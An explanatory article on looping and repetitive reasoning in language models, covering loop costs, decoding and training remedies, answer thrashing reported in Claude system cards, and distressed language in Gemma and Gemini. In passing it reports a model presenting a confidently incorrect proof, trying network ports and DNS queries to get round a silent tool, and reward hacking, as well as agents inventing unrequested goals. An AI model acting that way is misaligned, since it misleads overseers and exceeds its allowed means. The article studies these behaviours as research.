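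Companies can also misdiagnose individual cases. When users complained in the Google forum thread *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, one reply suggested that the agent had met an unexpected error and tried too hard to fix it. The reply added that unclear criteria for success often cause such loops. One user answered that the agent had clearly been told to investigate three bugs and report on them without fixing anything. Another, who used Antigravity eight hours a day, said that the loops had first appeared the day before and suspected a change on Google's side. The thread ends without a confirmed cause.

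Users noticed many of these loops because the repeated text appeared on the screen. When the reasoning is hidden, a user sees only a long wait, so a loop is harder to diagnose. The user who posted *Claude Opus in Antigravity sometimes stalls on thinking, then the output degrades* reported unusually long waits followed by poor answers, and suspected that the agent program was looping. The cause could have been a semantic loop, a slow server or a hard problem. Forum reports therefore probably overrepresent verbatim loops, which are easy to recognise from a few lines.

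User reports are also a poor way to compare companies. Several users wrote on Google's forum that Claude models don't loop like Gemini, but most people go there to discuss Google's products. When Duan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on the same problems, the two looped at similar rates.

### What loops cost

The direct cost of a single loop is usually small. Google's introductory price for Gemini 3.8 Flash is $3.75 per million output tokens. If reasoning counts as output, a 16,000-token loop like Asai's would cost six cents. The 256 kB trace from Cursor, roughly 64,000 tokens at about four characters per token, would cost 24 cents. But a company with a million requests a day, 4% of which ended in 16,000-token loops, would spend $2,400 a day on reasoning that produced no answers.

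Users tend to complain more about quotas and lost work. Many have subscriptions with a fixed allowance, and a loop can use up a large part of it. The user whose agent kept rereading files reported that a single round used a big share of the quota. Antigravity showed only a percentage, so the user couldn't check the number of tokens.

Stopping a loop automatically can also waste work and tokens. Cursor sometimes ends a session with the error "Unrecoverable agent model looping detected". *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes* is a user's report that this kept happening with Gemini models from 23 December 2025, after the agent had been making changes for several minutes. The user could only try again, which undid every change since their last message, and the tokens still counted towards the limit. The user didn't describe any repetition, so some of these errors may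 have been false alarms. In *Agent looping error on cursor 2.3*, a Cursor representative confirmed that looping with Gemini 3 Flash was a known problem and that the engineers' ticket included notes about billing.

The reports rarely include the time lost, which is likely to be greatest when an agent works unattended. For example, the developer who used Gemini 3.5 Flash in a team of agents often didn't notice for a while that one of them had got stuck.

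## What prevents or breaks a loop?

The simplest safeguard is a limit on how many tokens a model can write. This ends every loop, but often before the model has answered. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), a study of models that write programs, allows 32,000 tokens per run, and a model still reasoning at that point has produced no program to test. A better remedy prevents the loop, or breaks it while the model still has enough tokens left to answer. But interrupting a model may also stop reasoning that would have succeeded.

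### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature removes most verbatim loops on contest problems, but the reasoning traces remain longer than necessary. Pipis and colleagues found that the OpenThinker students still wrote longer responses than their teacher, QwQ-32B, at temperatures where the students had largely stopped looping. Randomness gets a student out of a loop but doesn't correct its learning errors, so the student still takes useful steps less often than it should.

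In the star-graph experiments, raising the temperature reduced looping whether the learning errors were large or small, so the reduction is weak evidence about what caused a loop. The length of the remaining traces is better evidence, because walks at a temperature of 1 were much too long only when the errors were large.

Numerical loops often persist at a temperature of 1.0. Duan and colleagues report that at this setting, Qwen3-32B produced statement loops on less than 1% of LoopBench problems but numerical loops on 18%. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so it does little to break a loop once the next digit of the repeating block is almost certain.

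Nucleus sampling can make repetition certain. Duan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9, so any token with a probability of at least 0.9 is the only candidate. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. Suppose a loop has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. With plain sampling, the chance of one more exact copy is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the chance of ten more is about 0.6%. With a threshold of 0.9, the loop continues as long as those probabilities stay above 0.9.

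Chen and Wang tested this by giving eleven open models texts repeated up to 200 times. With a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the texts were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, compared with none under plain sampling.

Raising the temperature works better on statement loops than on digit loops, perhaps because statement loops often begin with paraphrase. At that stage, many next words are still plausible, and a random choice can lead the model out of the loop. A long string of digits may offer few such chances before the repetition becomes fixed.

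Whether raising the temperature can break a loop also depends on when it is applied. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, by default removes unlikely tokens before applying the temperature. If only one token remains, a higher temperature can't change the choice. Developers could turn off this removal, but the unlikely tokens are the ones that turned GPT-2's output into gibberish.

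### Penalising repetition

A fixed repetition penalty only raises the probability at which a position locks. With a nucleus threshold of 0.9, subtracting 1 from the repeated token's score raises that point from 0.9 to 0.961, and subtracting 3 raises it to 0.9945. The probability of repeating can rise past these values as a loop continues, so the penalty may delay the lock without preventing it.

Digits are a particularly difficult case for repetition penalties. In a long decimal expansion, all ten digits have already appeared, so the penalty applies to all of them. Duan and colleagues used a common type of penalty that divides positive scores by 1.1. If all ten digits have positive scores, this has the same effect on the choice between them as raising the temperature by 10%.

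A penalty that keeps growing can eventually break the loop. DRY (short for "don't repeat yourself") increases the penalty as the passage the model is copying gets longer. With default settings, it subtracts 0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2) from the score of any token that would extend a copied passage of M tokens, which is 0.8 for a two-token passage and about 70 for a ten-token one.

To protect formatting, the DRY penalty restarts its count of copied tokens at every newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. Chen and Wang found that the penalty can't exceed 4.29 if a loop never has more than six tokens between these marks. A position in such a loop stays locked if the model gives the next token a probability above about 0.9985. In their tests, 61% of locked texts with such short runs stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% of those with runs of eight tokens. Loops are most common in structured data,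 such as a list of names and values, which is full of these marks.

One solution is to count how often the same token has followed the same 24 tokens, and to triple the penalty with each further recurrence. Adding this count to DRY reduced loops in 1,800 structured outputs from 167 to 34, and none of those 34 ran to the length limit. The method detects only exact repeats, so it would miss semantic loops and lists of short entries in which only the numbering changes.

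Penalties can also damage correct reasoning. DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, perhaps because a correct derivation often has to copy a long expression exactly. When Chen and Wang used their count without DRY's length-based penalty, accuracy stayed at the level of the default settings and only one of the 1,800 structured outputs reached the limit, but lists contained fewer new items.

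In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found an even larger loss of accuracy with a frequency penalty, which grows each time the model uses a token. The penalty cut the 7B distilled Qwen's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems from 90.8% to 43.8%. Mathematics needs the same few symbols hundreds of times, and this penalty soon makes the model less likely to use them. A presence penalty, which stays the same however often a token appears, lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by only one point and raised it on two harder sets.

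### Predicting a loop before it starts

Duan and colleagues tried to predict statement loops before any sentence repeats. They used CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a standard method for detecting a lasting change in noisy measurements. It works like this:

1. After each sentence, take the average of the model's internal states over the sentence. A simple classifier, trained to tell looping text from normal text, turns this average into a score xᵢ. A higher score means the state looks more like a loop.
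2. Subtract r, the average score in traces that don't loop.
3. Add the result to a running total, which can't fall below zero: Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r).
4. Raise an alarm if the total stays above a threshold h for p sentences in a row. The best value of p was between 3 and 5, depending on the model.

Suppose the scores of seven sentences differ from r by 0.5, −0.8, 1.2, 1.0, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.3. The total rises to 0.5, falls back to 0, and then climbs to 1.2, 2.2, 3.6, 4.7 and 6.0. If h is 3 and p is 3, the alarm goes off at the seventh sentence. Brief rises usually don't trigger it, because the total falls again when the next scores are below r.

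Duan and colleagues tested the method on eight models, using LoopBench and greedy decoding. It predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition began, but raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of traces that never looped. Without the rule about several sentences in a row, it caught more loops (72% to 86%), but the false-alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

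Those false alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use. The test sets had about as many looping traces as normal ones, but most real traffic contains far fewer loops. Suppose 50 of 1,000 traces loop, and the detector flags 76% of looping traces and 28% of normal ones. It would flag 38 looping traces and 266 normal ones, so seven out of eight alarms would be false. Interrupting a normal trace could make the model fail at a task it would otherwise have completed.

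The false-alarm rate is also surprisingly high given how the researchers describe setting the threshold. For each model, they set h to at least 1.2 times the highest total among 50 normal traces. If the test traces were similar, only about 2% of them should have exceeded that highest total, let alone h. The two sets of traces may have differed, or the threshold may have been lower in practice.

### Cutting a loop short

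Xie and colleagues wait until repetition has begun. They split each trace into passages at the blank lines and count a passage as repetitive if a separate model rates it as at least 99% similar to an earlier one. Making all these comparisons during generation would be too slow, so they trained a classifier to recognise repetitive passages from the reasoning model's internal state at the blank line that follows. For the 7B distilled Qwen, it correctly classified 90% to 94% of passages under greedy decoding and 78% to 94% at a temperature of 0.6.

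Xie and colleagues' result supports the claim that a model's internal state contains information about repetition that an outside classifier can read. Their description of the models as "self-aware" when trapped goes further than this result, which doesn't show that the model uses the information.

When the classifier flags two passages in a row, the program cuts off the trace, adds a prompt to continue and lets the model generate a fixed number of further tokens. Under greedy decoding, this reduced the 7B model's average response on GPQA Diamond from 12,974 tokens to 6,027. Accuracy fell from 44.95% to 42.42%, a difference of five questions out of 198. At a temperature of 0.6, where the model loops less, the method saved only 14% of tokens and accuracy stayed the same.

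One of their comparisons measures how often the detector cuts off reasoning that would have succeeded. On grade-school problems at a temperature of 0.6, the 7B model was right 89.76% of the time without cuts. When the researchers cut flagged traces and didn't let the model continue, accuracy fell to 78.24%. The detector appears to have cut off a trace that would have reached a correct answer on more than a tenth of the problems. Letting the model continue after the cut brought accuracy back to 89.69%.

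Many flagged traces were also no longer repeating themselves. On AIME 2025 problems, 82% of the 7B model's passages after the cutting point were repetitive under greedy decoding, compared with 14% at a temperature of 0.6. Because the model often escapes by itself at the higher temperature, a program that cuts these traces should always let the model keep reasoning. This doesn't always work, since some models fell into a new loop after the cut.

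Duan and colleagues left the trace in place and inserted an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer" after three repeats of a sentence block or 20 repeats of a digit block. Depending on the model, 58% to 82% of statement loops then ended within 4,000 tokens. When they inserted the instruction at the early warning instead, 66% to 88% ended within that limit.

These figures count traces in which the model finished reasoning, whether or not the answer was correct. In the puzzle about twelve people, Qwen3-32B had already found both valid solutions and kept looking for a mistake, so an instruction to conclude could have produced a correct answer. OpenThinker-3 1.5B got stuck when it had barely started on the six-words problem, so it would have had to guess if it had concluded there.

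### Stopping once the answer is stable

An early-exit rule stops the reasoning when further steps no longer change the answer. For example, a program could ask the model for its current answer every few hundred tokens and end the reasoning after getting the same answer three times in a row. The rule suits loops that begin after the model has solved the problem, which are common in Phi-4-reasoning. It is less useful if the model has no answer yet, because it either never triggers or ends the reasoning on a repeated guess.

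A model that makes a mistake early on may repeat it at every check, so a rule that stops the model after three identical answers in a row could stop it before it finds the error. Accuracy also fell somewhat when Kang and colleagues cut reflections short.

A decoding program can also block words such as "Wait" and "But". This might prevent a statement loop if the words help cause it, but if they are only a symptom, the model will probably repeat itself in other words. Blocking them would also make it harder for the model to start a useful correction.

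### Restarting before the mistake

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* that a model often can't recover because an early mistake is still in its context. They define a thinking trap as the earliest passage containing an error that severely restricts the later reasoning, such as a false assumption or an unjustified leap. Some loops fit this definition, including the repeated contradiction about the last digit, E. Other traps aren't loops, since a model can develop a false assumption in new ways for thousands of tokens.

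The researchers examined 484 wrong answers that four models gave to hard mathematics problems and found traps in 89% of them. This figure is less striking given how they found the traps. They gave another language model the correct answers and asked it to identify exactly one trap in each trace, or to reply that there was none. A wrong answer usually contains a serious mistake, and a model that knows the right answer can easily label that mistake a trap.

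Their experiment on where to restart is stronger evidence that the earlier text helps keep the model stuck. For gpt-oss-20B, restarting just before the predicted trap led to a correct answer 17.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% when restarting from a later point where the model had tried to check or repair its work, and 4.3% from a random point. But more than four-fifths of the restarts before the trap still failed, so removing the mistake from the context is often not enough.

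The full method, TAAR, uses a small model trained to predict where the trap is and how likely the reasoning model is to escape without help. If that likelihood is at least 0.6, the trace continues. Between 0.1 and 0.6, the reasoning model starts again from just before the trap. At 0.1 or below, it restarts at a higher temperature or with an added instruction to rethink the problem from scratch.

Chen, Yu and colleagues tested TAAR on four mathematics contests and GPQA Diamond. These are the average accuracies:

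| Model | Without restarts | With TAAR | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.9% | 50.6% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 64.5% | 69.1% | 29.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67.0% | 68.5% | 39.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 80.6% | 79.2% | 20.1% |

The method helped the three smaller models, particularly the 8B one, but not the largest. Chen, Yu and colleagues suggest that a strong model's reasoning is often nearly correct, so a restart can throw away useful work. They saw the same problem when they restarted at every predicted trap, whatever the chance of escape. On the four benchmarks in that comparison, gpt-oss-20B averaged 69.1% with those restarts, 71.5% with none and 73.9% with TAAR. Restarts are therefore worthwhile only if the program can predict fairly well which traces won't recover by themselves.

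### Changing the training

If loops come from errors in learning, better training should prevent them without interrupting the model. Pipis and colleagues found good evidence for this in the star-graph task. They changed only the training walks, making them favour untried spokes, and the model's loops under greedy decoding disappeared. It is uncertain whether this would work for real reasoning traces, because it is much harder to recognise when two passages of mathematics represent the same choice.

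They also suggest, but haven't tested, finding the points in a teacher's traces that the student predicts badly and adding short hints there. A hint could make the correct next step easier to learn, so that restating the problem is no longer the most likely choice.

For some tasks, developers can leave reasoning traces out of the training data. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* compares models trained directly on finished story reviews with models trained on reasoning followed by the same reviews. The first group nearly always completed their reports, and their scores agreed better with the reference scores. The other models' loops started in the reasoning, a step the first group didn't have. The comparison doesn't show whether the traces taught the models to loop or just gave them more room to do so. Leaving out the traces also doesn't solve the problem for tasks that need long reasoning.

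A length penalty in reinforcement learning is a more general method. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token, which can train a model to give up on hard problems. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty subtracts 0.1 for every 10,000 tokens. If a model uses 20,000 tokens on a hard problem and solves it 5% of the time, the average reward for trying is 0.05 − 0.2, or −0.15. A wrong guess after 500 tokens earns −0.005. Training would then favour guessing, although trying is the only way to solve the problem. A reward for stopping before the limit has the same weakness, because a model can earn it with a quick guess.

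Unlikelihood training, an older method, teaches a model to assign lower probability to repeated text. This targets repetition more directly than a length penalty, which can shorten useful reasoning as well as loops. Shorter traces after training with a length penalty therefore don't prove that the penalty fixed the cause of looping.

Developers can also edit a finished model, as Lazaridis and colleagues did with Gemma 4. A successful edit may work just by pushing the model off its usual path, much as a higher temperature does. This could explain why random edits sometimes worked too.

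### Limits and detectors in agent programs

An agent program can check for repeated actions as well as repeated text. A basic detector compares each action and its result with recent ones and intervenes after, say, three identical pairs in a row. This misses an agent that alternates between two actions, such as making an edit and then undoing it. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* describes a way to find longer cycles in text. The method takes the last 64 characters of a trace, finds the nearest earlier copy, and treats the distance between them as the possible length of the repeating block. An agent program could search its list of actions in the same way.

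Repeating an action is sometimes correct. An agent that is waiting for a large program to compile may check twenty times whether it has finished and get the same result each time. A detector that doesn't distinguish this kind of waiting from a loop would stop a task that was going well. It helps to record whether anything outside the agent could have changed since the last attempt, though a program can't always determine this.

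Cursor's detector seems to have missed at least one very long loop, and it may also have ended sessions that were working normally. False alarms do much less harm if the detector pauses the agent, saves its work and lets the user decide whether to continue.

A limit on the number of steps ends the loops that detectors miss, but it can also stop an agent that is making progress. A 50-step limit stops an agent that has run the same failing test 50 times, and also one that has repaired 50 of 60 files. The limit does the least harm if the agent can report what it has finished and continue from there.

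Lower effort settings reduce how much a model reasons, which can help with overthinking, as the results for Claude Opus 5 suggest. But they don't detect loops, and they leave less reasoning for difficult tasks. The user or developer usually has to choose the setting before knowing how difficult the task will be.

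## What does it show when a model writes that it cannot stop?

Some models caught in a loop write that they keep making the same mistake, or that they are about to stop, and then carry on. Anthropic describes one form of this, which it calls answer thrashing, in the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The model works out one answer, writes a different one, notices the mismatch, and does the same thing again.

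The card's example comes from a training problem about the area of a triangle. The model reached the equation −(1/2)S = −12, which gives S = 24, but wrote 48. It worked out 24 again and wrote 48 again. It wrote that it kept giving 48 by accident, then stated in capitals that the answer was 24, then wrote "I think a demon has possessed me." Near the end it wrote that it would type 48 because its fingers were possessed. It derived 24 one last time but gave 48 as its final answer.

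### Where the 48 came from

The answer key for this problem wrongly gave 48, so during training the model earned more reward for that answer than for the correct one, 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with incorrect labels, and suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer but could still work out the right one.

A model can derive 24 and still write 48, because both the derivation and a memorised association affect the scores it uses to choose each token. Suppose that, at the point where the answer goes, the derivation adds 3 to the score of 24 and the memorised association adds 4 to the score of 48. If the two are otherwise equal, then at a temperature of 1 the model writes 48 about 73% of the time, even straight after deriving 24. Correcting the slip doesn't remove the association, so the model is about as likely to write 48 on the next attempt. Each 48 already written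 may also make another more likely.

Anthropic found support for this account in the model's internal activity. It traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers have matched to a concept. A second tool, which describes internal activity in words, produced explanations such as "the standard answer is 48" from a token in the problem statement.

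The model correctly noticed that it was repeating itself but was wrong about the cause. "I keep writing 48" was true, but the model had the transcript in its context, and anyone reading it could have said the same. The talk of demons and possessed fingers did not help find the wrong label. A sentence like "I can't stop" is therefore good evidence that the preceding text is repetitive, but much weaker evidence about what is causing the repetition.

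Anthropic also found features related to emotion. One that represents panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress, and in roughly 0.5% of all reinforcement learning episodes. A feature for frustration was active in some cases of thrashing. It was also active when the model tried to evaluate an integral I and every method led back to I = I, although the model wrote "This is amazing" in that case. These features do not consistently match what the text expresses, which is a reason for some caution about their names.

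### Later Claude models

Anthropic revised its explanation in the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Incorrect labels could not account for every case, because the model also thrashed on things like variable names in code. *Answer Thrashing*, a web summary of the card, describes a case where the model was supposed to type "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences can cause thrashing whether or not they are answers.

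Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. This implies a rate of around one transcript in 3,000 for Opus 4.6. In most cases Mythos Preview recovered and gave the right output, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list. Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and doesn't expect thrashing to be at all common outside training for either model.

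For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also averaged the internal representations of emotion concepts over 40 cases of thrashing. "Stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. "Safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse. This evidence is more systematic than the evidence from Opus 4.6. But a model needs some representation of anger to write angry text, so the pattern alone doesn't establish that the model feels anything.

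Two longer transcripts involve tasks the model could not complete. In one, Mythos Preview had to prove an inequality that cannot be proved as stated. The representation of "desperate" rose through the failed attempts and dropped when the model settled for a trivial case in which the free variables are zero. The model then went over that approach 56 times and confidently presented an incorrect proof.

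In the other, the model needed a command-line tool that returned no output, and it made 847 attempts. Its workarounds kept changing, so this was not a simple action loop. The model tried writing its output as file names, opening network ports, and sending data through DNS queries, the lookups that turn web addresses into numbers. "Frustrated" peaked within the first dozen or so failures, while "desperate" built up slowly. One comment in the model's code read "This is getting desperate".

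The card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that high expressed distress during training peaked at 0.2% of sampled transcripts, compared with 0.4% for Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. These figures cover any strong frustration or anxiety, so they can't be compared with the rates for thrashing. The probability problem on which Opus 5 switched answers 30 times also differs from thrashing, because the model could not decide which answer to give. A thrashing model has already settled on one answer but writes the other.

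### The Gemini session

In *The age of neurotic AI is here*, the psychiatrist Tom Pollak discusses a Google Gemini session posted on Reddit. The user had asked a fairly standard biomedical question. Instead of answering, the model printed what looked like its hidden reasoning, which started with a plan and moved on to instructions to itself, promises of rigour, and a very long run of affirmations.

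The model then wrote several times that it was finished. It continued the mantra after writing "Okay, I'm done with the mantra" and again after writing that it would just output the text. After a series that included "I will sigh. I will groan. I will moan", it wrote that it was seriously done, then started again. Finally, it wrote "Okay, really done. Writing now" and gave an ordinary answer.

The wording of the announcement that worked doesn't distinguish it from the ones that failed. As with the "End thought" lines in Antigravity, writing about being done doesn't end the reasoning. Each failed announcement also stays in the context as an example of an announcement followed by more affirmations. Pollak explains similarly how the self-talk kept itself going.

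He contrasts the session with the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported in Claude 4 models. When two copies of the model talked to each other for a long time, their conversation could drift into calm, repetitive lines that resembled mantras. The emotional tone is the opposite of Gemini's but the repetition is similar, which suggests that anxiety doesn't cause models to repeat themselves.

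Pollak goes further and argues that the distinction between real and simulated neurosis collapses, because people also improvise explanations of their own minds and mistake them for observations. This doesn't follow, because a person can be wrong about why they are anxious and still be anxious, and there is other evidence for the anxiety, such as a racing heart or years of avoiding lifts. The Gemini session is also a single transcript from an online post, so it can illustrate the behaviour but not establish how often it happens or what causes it.

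### Provoking distress on purpose

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) got models to write distressed text under controlled conditions. They gave a model a task and rejected every answer it gave, for up to eight turns. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and the usual rejection was a neutral "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model rated about 4,000 responses from each tested model for frustration, on a scale from 0 to 10.

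Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or higher for distressed language in more than 70% of its eight-turn conversations, while every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families did so in less than 1%. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. In one response at the top of the scale, it wrote that it was giving up and ended with crying emojis. Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised abjectly but stayed coherent. The set-up resembles the 2025 sessions in which Gemini failed to fix a bug and called itself a disgrace. However, a response can score highly for distressed language without looping.

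To find out where the distress came from, Soligo and colleagues compared base models with their finished versions by having each continue paraphrased openings from Gemma's frustrated responses. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved broadly alike, and all sometimes produced distress. Further training reduced it in Qwen and OLMo but increased it in Gemma. When the openings were still neutral, the finished Gemma introduced strong frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo.

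Soligo and colleagues removed almost all of the distress with a small amount of training. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another, on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated responses to number puzzles. The share of high-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3%. The drop extended to questions unrelated to puzzles, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Telling the model to stay calm worked less well, and training it only on calm examples didn't work.

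Getting out of a spiral was harder than avoiding one. When the retrained model had to continue a response that already expressed extreme frustration, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or higher, about the same share as for the base model. None of the models recovered consistently. Text already in the context seems to sustain distress much as it sustains a loop, so training that prevents the first distressed sentence may do little once the context contains several.

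Follow-up work suggests that the problem depends heavily on the version of the model. Shah and Africa, in *Gemma Gets Help*, extended the rejections to 20 turns and found that Gemma's frustration kept rising. Dhoot, Shah and Africa (2026), in *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, did not get the same result with a newer version, though they think it could be worth changing the number of turns or the content of the prompts.

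### How close is this to obsessive-compulsive disorder?

Watson and Hessami offer "obsessive-computational disorder" only as an analogy, which can be judged against the clinical criteria for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, *DSM-5-TR*, defines obsessions as recurrent thoughts, urges or images that a person experiences as intrusive and unwanted, and that usually cause marked anxiety. The person tries to ignore, suppress or neutralise them. Compulsions are repetitive physical or mental acts that the person feels driven to perform to reduce distress or prevent something dreaded. The symptoms must also be time-consuming (for example, taking more than an hour a day) or cause significant distress or impairment.

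Answer thrashing partly resembles an intrusive thought, because the number 48 keeps coming back even though the model's output repeatedly rejects it. Clinically, a thought is unwanted because of how it feels, and nobody can observe whether the number is unwanted in that sense. Many loops don't even include the rejection. OpenThinker-3 1.5B wrote that the word is the two letters in order, and its output never contained an objection to this.

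Resistance is easier to see. Opus 4.6 corrected itself and wrote emphatically that the answer was 24, and Gemini wrote that it was stopping. Researchers could in principle test whether this text affects the answer by deleting it from the context and measuring whether 48 becomes more or less likely. If the probability doesn't change, the text only looks like resistance.

The largest difference from human compulsion is in relief. A person who fears contamination feels briefly better after washing, and on the standard behavioural account that relief is why the washing persists. In Anthropic's averages, the negative representations stayed high throughout the thrashing and fell only when it ended, so even by that measure the repetition brought no relief. One transcript is a closer match. The "desperate" representation dropped when Mythos Preview settled for the trivial case, and 56 rounds of the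 same approach followed. But this is a single transcript, and the drop came before the repetition, when the model decided how to proceed.

Wasted tokens and failed tasks are the obvious counterpart to lost time, although they mostly harm the user. The hour-a-day threshold has no natural equivalent in models. A person's obsessions also persist from day to day, while a new conversation clears the context that sustained a loop. The model can still repeat a memorised answer if it is given the same problem again.

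The Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, may be a better human comparison for answer thrashing. When the word "red" appears in blue ink, people are slower and sometimes say "red", because reading is so well practised. They know the right answer and notice the slip, yet the slip isn't considered a compulsion.

### What the distressed language could mean

Psychiatric terms could be useful purely for describing behaviour, but only if the symptoms they group together tend to occur together. A model prone to endless checking would then also be prone to outbursts, and one remedy would help with both. The Claude models are weak evidence against this. Opus 5 was less prone than Opus 4.8 to repeated reversals during training, but more prone to frustrated outbursts. A comparison across many models would be more convincing, and if the symptoms did cluster, the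 label would be worth keeping.

Another possibility is that a fault in generation produces the repetition, and the model then adds what people tend to write when they are stuck. Several observations fit this explanation. Some loops contain no distress, such as the 1,000 tokens of "are" from Opus 4.6, and the bliss loops were serene. Base models, which have only learned to continue what they read, also produce distressed text. A reader of *Gemma Needs Help* on LessWrong, an online forum, suggests that a model under unusual pressure may fall back on its early training and imitate people acting irrationally in a crisis. Soligo has proposed giving the base and finished versions of Gemma the same frustrated context and comparing everything they are likely to write next. Close agreement would favour the fallback explanation, and a large difference would suggest that later training had shaped the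 response.

Imitated distress may still affect what a model does. One commenter on Shah and Africa's post argues that a model which has learned human emotions from text will probably have learned their effects on behaviour too. Some evidence hints at this. In some transcripts, the "desperate" and "frustrated" representations rose before Mythos Preview engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. In Gemma, the successful retraining had to change the middle layers of the network, and it lowered internal measures of emotion as well as reducing the distressed wording. An experiment could test whether distress helps sustain a loop by turning down only these emotion representations while the model is repeating itself. If the loop ended sooner, the distress would be part of the cause, whereas if the model went on repeating itself in a calmer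 tone, the distress would be affecting only the wording.

Even a causal role wouldn't settle whether the model suffers. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic assumes that human-like expressions of distress would be experienced as distress "if they are experienced at all", and acknowledges that its assessments don't address whether the model has experiences. More examples of thrashing wouldn't show whether it does. To conclude that the model suffers, we would need independent reasons to think that systems of this kind can have experiences, such as a well-supported theory of consciousness. Given those, it would matter whether the negative states arise before any distressed words, persist across contexts, and affect what the model chooses.

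The model's own reports add little evidence. When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6 before release, one instance called thrashing a candidate for "genuinely bad experience", on the grounds that something external to its reasoning was overriding its computation. But the model has no memory of its training episodes, and Anthropic had shown it a draft of the card in some of these interviews. The word "external" is also questionable, since the same network produces both the memorised 48 and the derivation of 24. Such reports also change with context. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 put the chance that it deserves moral consideration at 41%, and at 15–35% after seeing the draft card and internal documents. He argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had been trained to answer them.

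Training a model not to express distress would make the question harder to study. Soligo and colleagues found no sign that their method merely hid the distress in Gemma, but they warn that a more capable model could learn to suppress the expression and keep the underlying state. Fixing the cause avoids this problem. For example, correcting a wrong answer key removes one source of thrashing whether or not the model feels anything. Anthropic has used signs of negative affect in training to find and fix badly framed tasks.

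## How can a loop be told apart from the invention of a new goal?

In *Psychopathia Machinalis*, Watson and Hessami call the invention of goals "goal-genesis delirium" and define it as the spontaneous generation and pursuit of "unrequested, self-invented subgoals with conviction". They presume its risk is moderate, one step above that of obsessive-computational disorder. They attribute it to unpruned planning and rewards for showing initiative. They expect it mainly in highly autonomous systems, where they think it will grow into mission creep if nobody intervenes.

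"Unrequested" is too broad a criterion for this disorder. A user who asks an agent to book a train doesn't ask it to open a timetable, compare fares or find the payment page, but the agent has to come up with these subgoals itself to complete the task. An aim is a new goal only if it serves no instructed objective, and a short description of the behaviour often isn't enough to establish that.

### What the pilot study measured

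Watson and Hessami tested their categories by having twelve professional colleagues choose the best of three diagnoses for each of 20 short descriptions of real incidents. Three of the colleagues rated themselves as novices, six as adept and three as experts. On average, 83.8% of them, or about ten of the twelve, chose the most common answer.

This is well above chance, although chance agreement is higher than you might expect. If twelve people guess at random among three options, the most common answer gets about 48% of the votes on average, because one option usually comes out ahead by luck.

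For one pair of experts, Watson and Hessami also calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of vignettes on which the two experts agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.70, which a widely used guideline classes as substantial agreement. If pₑ is one third, the experts agreed on 16 of the 20 vignettes. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.63, so 0.70 is a rough estimate.

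One vignette concerns Auto-GPT, a program released in March 2023 that had a language model split a user's goal into subtasks and work through them unattended. Early users reported that it kept repeating redundant tasks and ran up large bills without producing anything useful. The raters could choose obsessive-computational disorder, goal-genesis delirium or recursive curse syndrome, in which the output degrades into chaos. Watson and Hessami don't report how the votes on this vignette divided, and an average of 83.8% over 20 vignettes is compatible with an even split on this one.

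Even a unanimous vote would be hard to interpret, because a rater could pick the right answers by matching words in the vignettes to words in the options. The first vignette's title describes Auto-GPT as "looping aimlessly", and the text beside obsessive-computational disorder mentions "useless, repetitive reasoning loops". Another vignette describes an "invented" mission that the user had not requested, and one of its options is a model that "invents and pursues its own new goals". A third vignette and one of its options both contain the phrase "lies about its own reasoning".

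Agreement among raters also doesn't show that everything in a category has the same cause. Everyone who labelled the Auto-GPT vignette read the same few sentences, which describe what the program did but not why. The program may have lost track of the subtasks it had finished, as developers suspected at the time. The model may also have been copying its own earlier output, or pursuing an aim its users never noticed. The vignette would read the same in each case, and raters would presumably give it the same label.

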